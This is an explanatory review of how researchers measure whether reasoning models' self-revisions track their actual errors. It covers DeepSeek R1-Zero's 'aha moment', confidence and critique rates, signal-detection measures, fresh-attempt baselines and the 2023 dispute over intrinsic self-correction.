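# Whether reasoning-model revisions track their actual errors

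## What a revision is and what it might show

A reasoning model is a language model (a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens) trained to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. This working, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens on a school mathematics problem. The model often writes something like "wait", goes over a step again, and sometimes changes its answer. This looks like the model catching its own mistake, and researchers can measure whether it is, though mostly on models with public weights. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of its comparison because the companies release only summaries of those models' traces.

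### An example

Suppose a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 39 pencils. How many are left? A model might write this (the trace is invented):

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so there are 398 pencils. 398 − 39 = 359. The answer is 359. Wait, let me check 17 × 4. 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 68, not 58. So there are 408 pencils, and 408 − 39 = 369. The answer is 369.

The figure 359 is a *candidate answer*, an answer in the trace that the model may still change. The passage that goes back over 17 × 4 is a *check*, which is any passage that re-examines an earlier step or answer, whether or not anything changes. A *revision* is any point at which the model replaces an earlier step, method or answer with a different one, as it does here when it replaces 58 and then 359. Nobody told the model that 359 was wrong, and it had no calculator, so this is *intrinsic self-correction*,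 which means revising an answer with no outside information about whether it is right. Despite the name, the term also covers revisions that make the answer worse.

Now keep the words and change the arithmetic:

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so there are 408 pencils. 408 − 39 = 369. The answer is 369. Wait, let me check 17 × 4. 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 68. Yes. The answer is 369.

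The "wait" looks just the same, but there was nothing to catch. Or the check can happen and fail:

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so there are 398 pencils. 398 − 39 = 359. The answer is 359. Wait, let me check 17 × 4. Yes, that is 58. The answer is 359.

Both of these are *confirmatory checks*, which leave the work as it was, right or wrong.

The first trace alone could have come from a model that writes "wait, let me check" only when something has gone wrong, or from one that writes it after every answer and happened to catch a mistake this time. We can tell the two apart only with a large number of traces, sorted by whether they contain a mistake.

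### Where the long traces come from

DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The purest case is R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reward alone, starting from an ordinary language model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each question the training program sampled 16 attempts and scored each one on whether the final answer was correct and whether the text followed a set layout. It then compared each attempt with its group:

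advantage = (attempt's reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If we ignore layout, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

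That score doesn't depend on the quality of the intermediate steps. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, objects that every token leading to a right answer is rewarded, including those in dead ends. He thinks it strange to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the model has learned something about process.

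During training, R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek's researchers credit the extra length with giving the model room to verify its work and try alternatives. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second explanation for the length, which could also be true. The training formula divides each attempt's influence by its length, so a long wrong attempt is penalized less per token than a short wrong one, and the model drifts towards long wrong attempts.

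What this kind of reward favors, then, is rechecking that raises the share of right final answers on average. A model could get there by rechecking where it has gone wrong. It could also recheck everything and repair a little more than it spoils. The training signal does not distinguish the two. (R1 itself is a more mixed case than R1-Zero, since DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style thinking. Some of its manner is presumably imitation.)

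### The "aha moment"

Much of the interest in revisions goes back to one trace in DeepSeek's report of January 2025. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was looking for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. It squared the equation twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some lines that the report omits, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers said this was an aha moment for them too, and took it as a sign that a model given only the right incentives will work out how to rethink a problem.

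The extract DeepSeek printed is famous, but it shows only a model starting over, with no visible error or repair. The quartic equation is correct. After the "wait", the model squares the same equation in the same way, and the text breaks off before any answer. There may have been a mistake in the omitted lines.

DeepSeek also counted how often R1-Zero used ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. But responses grew longer during training. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long as the base model's, so it is not clear that these words made up a larger share of the text. The spike in "wait" also came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the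 maximum response length.

The behavior was also not entirely new. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reward training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports reflection throughout pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In one example, the experimenters added "Wait," after a model's own wrong working, and the model then wrote that it had probably got it wrong. This shows some ability to reconsider, although the added word itself hints that something is wrong.

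### Finding revisions in a trace

Searching for words is the simplest way to find revisions, but "wait" is a poor marker, partly because how often a model writes it depends heavily on the text in its training data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, followed the word through the training histories of open models. In 18 reward-training runs that began from models without it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from every stage, the word went from at most 0.04 uses per thousand tokens to 4.03 during a middle stage of training whose data included reasoning traces. They also taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait" often and then trained it by reward. The word vanished from three million tokens of output while accuracy climbed from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. A model can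 recheck its work without using the word, so these counts don't show how often models recheck.

The word "wait" also has several uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before the model's probability for its answer jumps, which tend to extend or redirect the reasoning, from uses after the jump, which mostly introduce a double-check or a restatement. Kou and colleagues report that a panel of annotators read 27 uses of "wait" from OLMo-3 after the middle stage and judged only 15 to be reflective.

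"Wait" also follows correct work. Kou and colleagues gave a reward-trained version of OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except for an arithmetic error planted in one. "Wait" appeared within two sentences in 73.7 percent of the cases with an error and 25.4 percent of those without. If the same rates held for the model's natural mistakes, and one step in twenty was wrong, only about one "wait" in eight would follow a mistake.

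Liu and colleagues dropped "wait" and "try again" from their keyword list because of false positives, and kept stronger phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". But stronger phrases can produce false positives too. One response included an instruction to increase a number and "check again", which is just a way of working through cases. So most researchers now also have a second language model, a *judge*, assess the trace using a rubric that defines what counts as a revision.

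The rubrics differ in what they count as a revision. Roytburg and colleagues count changes of method and returns to earlier assumptions but exclude minor arithmetic corrections, so they might not count any revision in the pencil trace. They compared their judge with human readers on 60 traces using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.712 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but only 0.234 for how many times it occurred. Counts of revisions per trace therefore deserve much less trust than yes-or-no judgments.

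Model judges can also get the direction of a trend wrong. In a small, 60-sentence audit by Kou and colleagues, the share of sentences that revise rose over training from 1.3 to 15.9 percent according to the human labels, but fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent according to one of the two model judges.

Some definitions also assume that revisions respond to errors. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a model backtracks when it "actively identifies errors" and revises its method. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes backtracking as reaching a bad state and returning to an earlier step. Under these definitions we can't ask how often revisions respond to errors, because they all do by definition. We can ask it under the neutral definition, in which the model replaces something with something different.

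### Four things inside "self-correction"

In the first pencil trace, the model appears to notice that something is wrong, find the error (17 × 4), say what it is (58 should be 68), and correct it. "Self-correction" covers all four steps, but a model can do some of them without the others.

A model may recognize an error internally but have no way to correct it, as sometimes happened in earlier research that Xiang and colleagues cite. The main difficulty can be locating the error. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which telling a model where its error was improved its correction. A model can also make a *silent correction*, fixing an error without marking the change, as when it writes 58 and then continues with 68 a few lines later. Or it can explain a change with a reason unrelated to the actual error.

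Surprisingly, a model may correct errors without noticing them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detection, location and correction separately. A Claude model detected only 10 percent of its errors, against 82 percent for GPT-3.5, yet both corrected their errors at a higher rate than a stronger DeepSeek model did. A model that detects so few errors but still corrects a fair number may be solving the problem again and doing better the second time, and is probably not finding and fixing its errors. The result may not carry over to reasoning models, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model noticed an error because it corrected it.

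### From revising to monitoring

The popular reading of the "aha moment" is an argument in three steps:

1. Reasoning models revise their work.
2. They revise because the work is wrong, and mostly when it is wrong.
3. So they monitor their own reasoning.

*Monitoring* here means tracking whether one's own work is going wrong and using that to guide what one does next. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* that a model able to do this from its internal state alone would matter for safety. Whether models can do this also matters in practice, because some methods already treat words like "wait" as a measure of a model's doubt.

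The first step is true, although how often it happens depends on how researchers count it. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro required both a cue word and a judge's verdict that the strategy had changed. They found such shifts in only about 6 percent of more than a million traces, most of them from small Qwen and Llama models.

The second step combines two empirical claims, that a model revises mostly when it is wrong and that it does so because it is wrong. Evidence for the first would not establish the second. Hard questions produce more mistakes and may also produce more hesitation, so a model could revise mostly wrong work while responding only to difficulty. One way to hold difficulty fixed is to compare revisions on the same working with and without a planted error. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that the shifts they found are symptoms of unstable inference rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

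Even if the second step were established, the third would not follow without a standard for how accurate a model must be to count as monitoring its work. The standard can't be perfection, because people miss their own mistakes and still count as monitoring their work. It also has to require more than a statistical link between revisions and errors, because a model could produce one by hesitating slightly more often on hard questions. OLMo-3's "wait" falls somewhere between those limits, and more measurements of the same kind would not settle whether it is accurate enough to count as monitoring.

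## How to measure whether revisions follow errors

Researchers score a model's answer to every question twice, once before revision and once after. In the earlier experiments, the first answer is a complete response, which the model then revises in response to a second prompt. Inside a reasoning trace, the first answer is the first candidate answer, and the second is the model's final answer. Scoring a trace this way misses any correction made before the first candidate answer. If the model in the pencil example had changed 58 to 68 before writing a total, its first candidate answer would have been 369, and it would have been scored as correct from the start.

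### The four outcomes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then revises (the numbers are invented):

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The model corrects 60 wrong answers and spoils 40 right ones, so accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the four combinations of first and revised answers confident (right, right), unconfident (right, wrong), critical (wrong, right) and stubborn (wrong, wrong). These names suggest more about the model's psychology than the counts justify.

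Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to fill in the table. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows this with a published result for GPT-4, which got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right at first and 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. It therefore spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Since it started with nine wrong answers, it could have repaired none and spoiled eight, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so the share of its errors that it repaired could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

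### Confidence Level and Critique Score

Yang and colleagues reduce the table to two rates. The *Confidence Level*, or CL, is the share of initially right answers that stay right. The *Critique Score*, or CS, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, so it is another name for the wrong-to-right rate. In the example:

CL = 760 ÷ 800 = 95%

CS = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

The right-to-wrong rate is 1 − CL, or 5 percent. If a is the initial accuracy, then accuracy after revision is a·CL + (1 − a)·CS, and subtracting a gives the net gain:

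net gain = (1 − a)·CS − a·(1 − CL)

In this example, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, the same two points as before. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of questions with a completed table.

Some researchers use different names for the same rates, which is harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them the recovery rate and the harm rate, and Reitich calls them correction and corruption. A different denominator is more likely to mislead. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also reports wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong rates, but divides both by the total number of answers. In our example, this gives 6 and 4 percent, which look nearly balanced, while the conditional rates are 30 and 5 percent.

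A model can also get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate probabilities, in most cases by sampling each question several times. A question the model solves nine times out of ten counts mostly towards CL, and one it solves once in ten counts mostly towards CS. So the two scores are averages over different mixes of questions, with CS weighted towards harder ones.

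### When revision raises accuracy

The net gain is positive when

CS ÷ (1 − CL) > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side grows quickly as the model gets better:

| Initial accuracy | How many times the right-to-wrong rate the wrong-to-right rate must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

At 90 percent accuracy, a model has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision raises accuracy only if the wrong-to-right rate is more than nine times the right-to-wrong rate. Our invented model has a ratio of 6. It gains two points when it starts at 80 percent, but on an easier set of questions, where it starts at 90 percent, the same two rates lower its accuracy by 1.5 points. At 95 percent, as Reitich notes, a right-to-wrong rate above 1 in 19 lowers accuracy even if the model corrects every error.

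So a fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model's revisions are unrelated to its errors. In the 90 percent case, the model still turns wrong answers right six times as often as it turns right answers wrong. Zhang points out that this matters most for reasoning models, which already get most benchmark questions right. Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, are consistent with this. Self-correction lowered the accuracy of five non-reasoning models by 2.6 percentage points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones.

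A rise in accuracy is no better as evidence that revisions follow errors, because accuracy can rise even when a model spoils right answers at a higher rate than it fixes wrong ones. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent accuracy, then fixes 10 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 30 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy rises by two points because it started with four times as many wrong answers as right ones.

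### Repeated revision

Reasoning models often revise more than once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the same bookkeeping to many rounds. If CL and CS stay the same from round to round, then

Accₜ = CL·Accₜ₋₁ + CS·(1 − Accₜ₋₁)

where Accₜ is the accuracy after t rounds. There is one level of accuracy at which repairs and spoiled answers balance. They call it Upp. The distance from that level shrinks by a constant factor, α, in every round:

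Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

Upp = CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS)

α = CL − CS

With CL at 0.95 and CS at 0.30, Upp is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 85.7 percent, and α is 0.65.

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 80% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

"Upp" is short for upper bound, but if a model's initial accuracy is above Upp, its accuracy falls towards it. The break-even condition is that the initial accuracy is below Upp.

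The formula fitted well over five rounds on the eight models and eight datasets that Yang and colleagues tried. They also artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama-3-8B to values between 0 and 100 percent, and the accuracy ended up at the same level each time. But in these experiments the model saw only its latest answer in each round. In a reasoning trace it sees everything it has written so far, and a third check may well go differently from the first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover long chains of thought.

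### Detecting an error without repairing it

In the pencil problem, the right answer is 369. One model writes 359 and keeps it. Another writes 359, then changes it to 379. Both count as "wrong before, wrong after" and lower the Critique Score equally, although the second model detected a real error and failed to fix it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) has a separate category for answers that the model changed but that stayed wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't distinguish a model that resists changing its answer from one that can't solve the question.

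To measure detection by itself, we can borrow from *signal-detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Treat an error as the signal. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of actual errors that the model flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct work that it flags by mistake. The model that changed 359 to 379 scores a hit. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

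d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the flags separate wrong work from right work. It is 0 if the model flags both equally often. The *criterion*, c, measures how much it takes for the model to flag anything. A positive c means that it flags reluctantly. Compare two invented models:

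| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Model B | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

The two models are equally good at telling right from wrong, and Model A catches far more errors only because it flags more of everything. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models when they tested how models decide to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, yet they scored almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, on an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of case.

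For the OLMo-3 experiment with planted arithmetic errors, the same formulas give "wait" a d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion close to 0.

These measures don't depend on how common errors are. That is mostly an advantage, but it means they don't show how often a flag falls on a real error. If one answer in ten is wrong, only 17 percent of model A's flags fall on a real error, against 36 percent of model B's. d′ also depends on the errors in the test, since a blatant slip is easier to spot than a subtle one. And the formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. Nearly all the hit rates in that paper were close to 1, so the differences in d′ between models came only from false alarms. The correction also makes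 d′ depend on sample size. A perfect 50 out of 50 gives a z of 2.33, while 500 out of 500 gives 3.09.

Detection and repair fit together in a simple way if the model changes only what it flags. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets this out for a system that regenerates flagged claims:

wrong-to-right rate = H × share of flagged errors that the model repairs

right-to-wrong rate = F × share of false alarms that spoil the answer

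Suppose our invented model flagged 110 of its 200 wrong answers, corrected 60 and changed the other 50 to different wrong answers. Its hit rate is 55 percent, and it corrected 55 percent of the answers it flagged, which together give the wrong-to-right rate of 30 percent. Suppose it also flagged 80 of its 800 right answers, changed 40 to wrong answers and returned to the right answer in the other 40. Its false-alarm rate is then 10 percent and its d′ is 1.41. A study has to state what it counts as a flag, because a researcher who counted only changed answers would miss the 40 harmless false alarms and get a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a d′ of 1.77.

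The first equation may not hold for models that revise freely. If every repair starts with a flag, the wrong-to-right rate can't be higher than the hit rate. But the Claude model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* corrected 29.1 percent of its errors, nearly three times the share it detected, so most of its corrections must have happened without a reported detection.

### The fresh-attempt baseline

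A model can correct an error without detecting it by solving the question again and happening to get it right. Any study of revision therefore needs to estimate the results that re-solving alone would produce.

Take 100 easy questions, which a model solves 90 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it solves 30 percent of the time. It solves each question twice, and the second attempt takes no notice of the first. On average:

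| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| Total | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Of the 120 answers that were right at first, 90 stay right, so CL is 75 percent. Of the 80 that were wrong, 30 become right, so CS is 37.5 percent. The changes involved no judgment by the model, and accuracy is 60 percent both times. They still appear to follow the errors, because wrong answers become right more often (37.5 percent) than right answers become wrong (25 percent).

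The cause is the mix of questions. An answer that was right the first time probably belongs to an easy question, which the model will probably get right again. In general, if p is the chance of solving a given question, fresh attempts produce

CL − CS = variance of p across questions ÷ [a(1 − a)]

In the example this is 0.09 ÷ 0.24, or 0.375. The gap disappears only if all the questions are equally hard for the model. Yang and colleagues assume that CS will be no higher than the initial accuracy and CL no lower. Their results confirm this, but a model that simply tried again would produce the same pattern. Their standard self-correction prompt just repeats the question, with the earlier answer still visible to the model.

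The problem gets worse if we count every changed answer as a flagged error. On questions with many possible answers, two independent wrong attempts will rarely agree. If they never agree, all 80 wrong answers change, and the model gets a hit rate of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent without checking anything.

### What a study has to control for

The best way to control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong first answers to the same question. In the example, the second attempt is right 90 percent of the time on an easy question and 30 percent on a hard one, whether or not the first was right, so the apparent link between first and second answers disappears. Grouping questions by difficulty is a weaker control. Reitich tested grouping by using rates from one batch of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy after revision on another. When both batches had the same mix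 of difficulties, a single pair of rates did as well as separate rates for each level, with errors of about 0.8 points. When he reweighted the second batch to a single level at a time, the average error was 7.1 points with the single pair and 3.8 with separate rates.

Even on a single question, a right answer that survives more often than a fresh attempt would predict may only reflect a habit of keeping answers. Suppose the model keeps its first answer half the time, at random, and otherwise tries again. On an easy question its right answers now survive 95 percent of the time, but its wrong ones become right only 45 percent of the time, and its accuracy is still 90 percent. Accuracy changes only if the model is selective about what it redoes. If it flags wrong answers at rate H and right ones at rate F, and makes a fresh attempt at whatever it flags, then

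gain on a question = p(1 − p)(H − F)

This is positive exactly when the model flags errors more often than correct work. A gain in accuracy on the same questions is therefore better evidence of judgment than either CL or CS, provided the second attempts aren't better than the first for some other reason.

Extra computation is one such reason. A revised answer uses more tokens, and the first try may serve as a draft. A fair comparison uses the same number of tokens on new attempts, and small models' revisions often do no better than those attempts. According to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), two well-known reflection methods do worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), which tested small code models, reflecting on a failed program scored 6.1 points lower than blind resampling at the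 smallest model size. At the largest size, reflection matched resampling but took 2.5 times as much output. Models that saw their earlier program tended to write nearly the same one again.

*DecompGym* (2026) reports an opposite result from much newer models. After 119 failed first attempts at designing algorithms, a retry with reflection succeeded in 94 cases and a plain retry in 67. Reflection therefore added 27 successes over the plain-retry baseline. But the model read a judge's reasons for rejecting its first attempt, so this was not intrinsic self-correction.

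Researchers can also compare revisions with a random baseline. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen and colleagues had models go back to either the known location of a mistake or a random step and continue from there. If both had worked equally well, knowing the location would not have helped. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) similarly compares how often a model repeats the same type of failure after reflecting with the rate expected if failures were drawn at random from those seen on the same task.

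Another useful measure is how often the model flags an error. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, one reflection method retried only when the model judged its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all its answers right on both benchmarks, so the method never retried. It still looked like one of the better methods because it used so little compute. A high rate of self-correction isn't a good sign by itself either. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods with high correction rates ended up less accurate than methods that corrected less.

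Finally, a study that compares two models, or one model on two benchmarks, should report initial accuracy along with CL and CS, because the same rates can raise accuracy from one starting point and lower it from another. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, treats whether self-correction gives better final answers than other approaches as a separate research question, and a model could do well on that comparison but poorly on the other tests.

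### How good a checker has to be

Reflection can raise accuracy even if the model is a poor judge of its own work. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified kind of reasoning. A problem takes n steps. The model proposes each step, gets it right with probability μ, and then checks it. If it rejects the step, it tries again from the same point. If it accepts a wrong step, it can no longer reach the right answer. The checker makes two kinds of mistake:

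- e₋ is the chance that it rejects a right step.
- e₊ is the chance that it accepts a wrong step.

The theorem holds for an unlimited number of attempts, with all three probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Reasoning with checks is at least as accurate as reasoning without them if and only if

e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

The two are equally accurate only when the sum is exactly 1. To see why, note that without checks all n steps are right with probability μⁿ. With checks, the step that eventually gets through is right with probability

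μ(1 − e₋) ÷ [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

and this is larger than μ whenever right steps pass the check more often than wrong ones do.

In signal-detection terms, e₋ is the false-alarm rate F, and e₊ is 1 minus the hit rate H. (Yu and colleagues call an accepted wrong step a "false positive", the opposite of the usage here.) The condition then becomes H ≥ F, or d′ ≥ 0, so any sensitivity above chance will help. For example, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of finishing a ten-step problem correctly. A bad checker that catches 40 percent of wrong steps and rejects 30 percent of right ones raises this chance to 40 percent. If the checker instead catches 80 percent of wrong steps, the chance rises to 73 percent. So in this setting, a model that benefits from rechecking must have some sensitivity to error, but possibly very little.

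The theorem's assumptions are generous. Attempts cost nothing, and the tenth try at a step is as likely to be right as the first. In practice a string of rejected attempts probably means that the model is stuck. For that case Yu and colleagues prove that reflection still helps if

e₋ ÷ [k(1 − μ)] + e₊ < 1

where e₋ and μ are the values on the first attempt, e₊ is the highest value on any attempt, and k is the smallest factor by which the chance of proposing and accepting a right step changes from one attempt to the next. With μ at 0.9 and k at 0.8, the checker may reject at most 8 percent of right steps, even if it never accepts a wrong one. This condition guarantees an improvement but isn't necessary for one. It is also stricter than it needs to be, because it doesn't reduce to the original theorem when the chance stays constant and k is 1.

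The theorem also covers backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier step after m rejections in a row. On long enough problems, backtracking beats simple retrying if and only if the model rejects steps more often once it has gone wrong than while it is on track, and m is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − α), where α is the chance of rejecting a step while on track. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyzes search with a different model and gives a more specific condition. The model must be able to identify the earliest wrong step, because ruling out one failed attempt hardly narrows the search. It needs to do so only with some reasonable probability, after meeting the same failure several times.

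Yu and colleagues trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, from scratch to multiply and solve Sudoku puzzles. Reward training made the models more accurate on the kinds of problem they had trained on. But for multiplication, the checkers rejected fewer right steps and also accepted more wrong ones, so the false-alarm rate and the hit rate fell together, which is mainly a shift in criterion. Yu and colleagues explain that needless rejections use up a limited number of attempts, so training rewards a model for flagging less. If the same happens in large reasoning models, reward training could change how often they revise without making them any better at telling when they are wrong.

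## The dispute over self-correction without outside feedback

Researchers were arguing about self-correction before reasoning models existed, based on experiments in which they prompted a model a second time to revise its answer. The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, in which Jie Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of 2023. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still take their questions from this paper.

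### The 2023 argument

Huang and colleagues were responding to papers that reported large gains from self-correction. Their argument was:

1. The earlier gains depended on the correct answers, which determined when the model stopped revising.
2. Without that help, self-correction lowers accuracy.
3. Taking a majority vote over the same number of attempts works better than having models criticize each other.
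4. So models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

They also posed a puzzle. If a model can correct its answer, why didn't it give the correct answer in the first place?

In the earlier setup, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the process as soon as the model was right. The model could never change a right answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy could not fall. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent in at most two rounds of revision. Random guessing would do almost as well under this stopping rule. After a wrong first answer, guessing among the four untried options would find the right one within two tries half the time, which would raise accuracy to 87.9 percent.

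Huang and colleagues then took the answer key away. They told the model, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then asked it to improve the answer. Accuracy (in percent) fell, including on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Two rounds with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
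| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also got worse. Other prompt wordings sometimes lowered accuracy less. With a prompt to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a percentage point, or one question out of 200.

The voting result comes from a test of a different procedure, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers, so it is less direct evidence about self-correction. On GSM8K, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7 percent with one answer, 83.0 percent with nine responses produced in debate, and 88.2 percent with a majority vote over nine separate answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate helps because it provides several answers to choose from, not because of the criticism.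 They did not compare voting with the review prompts in the table, but voting would presumably have scored higher, since those prompts lowered accuracy.

GPT-4's losses don't establish that it judged its answers poorly. It started at 95.5 percent accuracy, so to break even it had to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones. A model with quite good judgment could still fall short of that. GPT-3.5's drop from 75.8 to 38.1 percent on CommonSenseQA is stronger evidence of poor judgment, because it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Switching 54 percent of its answers to another option at random would have lowered its accuracy about as much.

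### Did the prompts cause the drop?

Huang and colleagues suggested one reason for the collapse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request to find problems may push the model towards one of them. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (a different Liu from the one who studied R1-Zero) developed this into a full reply in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). They attributed the collapse to prompts that hint at a mistake and to a sampling temperature above zero, which adds randomness to the model's choice of each token.

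They compared the original "find problems" prompt with a more neutral one, which asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 went from 75.9 to 66.3 percent on CommonSenseQA with the original prompt, and from 75.9 to 76.0 percent with the neutral one. The number of answers that changed tells us more:

| GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA | "Find problems" | Neutral prompt |
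|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled, out of 927 | 149 | 11 |
| Wrong answers fixed, out of 294 | 32 | 12 |
| Wrong answers changed to other wrong answers | 43 | 17 |

The neutral prompt came out ahead by one question. It mainly made the model change far fewer answers, 40 instead of 224, which prevented most of the successful corrections as well as most of the harmful changes. It may also have made the model more selective, since d′ rises from 0.33 to 0.97 if we treat every changed answer as one the model flagged as wrong. But neither d′ figure accounts for the fresh-attempt baseline.

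The neutral prompt reversed the result for GPT-4 on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 94.5 to 95.0 percent, whereas it fell to 89.5 percent under the original prompt. Four models gained an average of between 0.6 and 1.1 points across the benchmarks. But on GSM8K, the original prompt gave GPT-3.5 a slightly larger gain than the neutral prompt did.

Temperature explains much less. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points on CommonSenseQA at temperature zero and 8.8 points at temperature 1. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues ran them at temperature zero. The 38-point drop remains unexplained, since GPT-3.5 lost only about 9 points with the same wording and temperature in the later study. Liu and colleagues list a newer version of the model, which may account for the difference.

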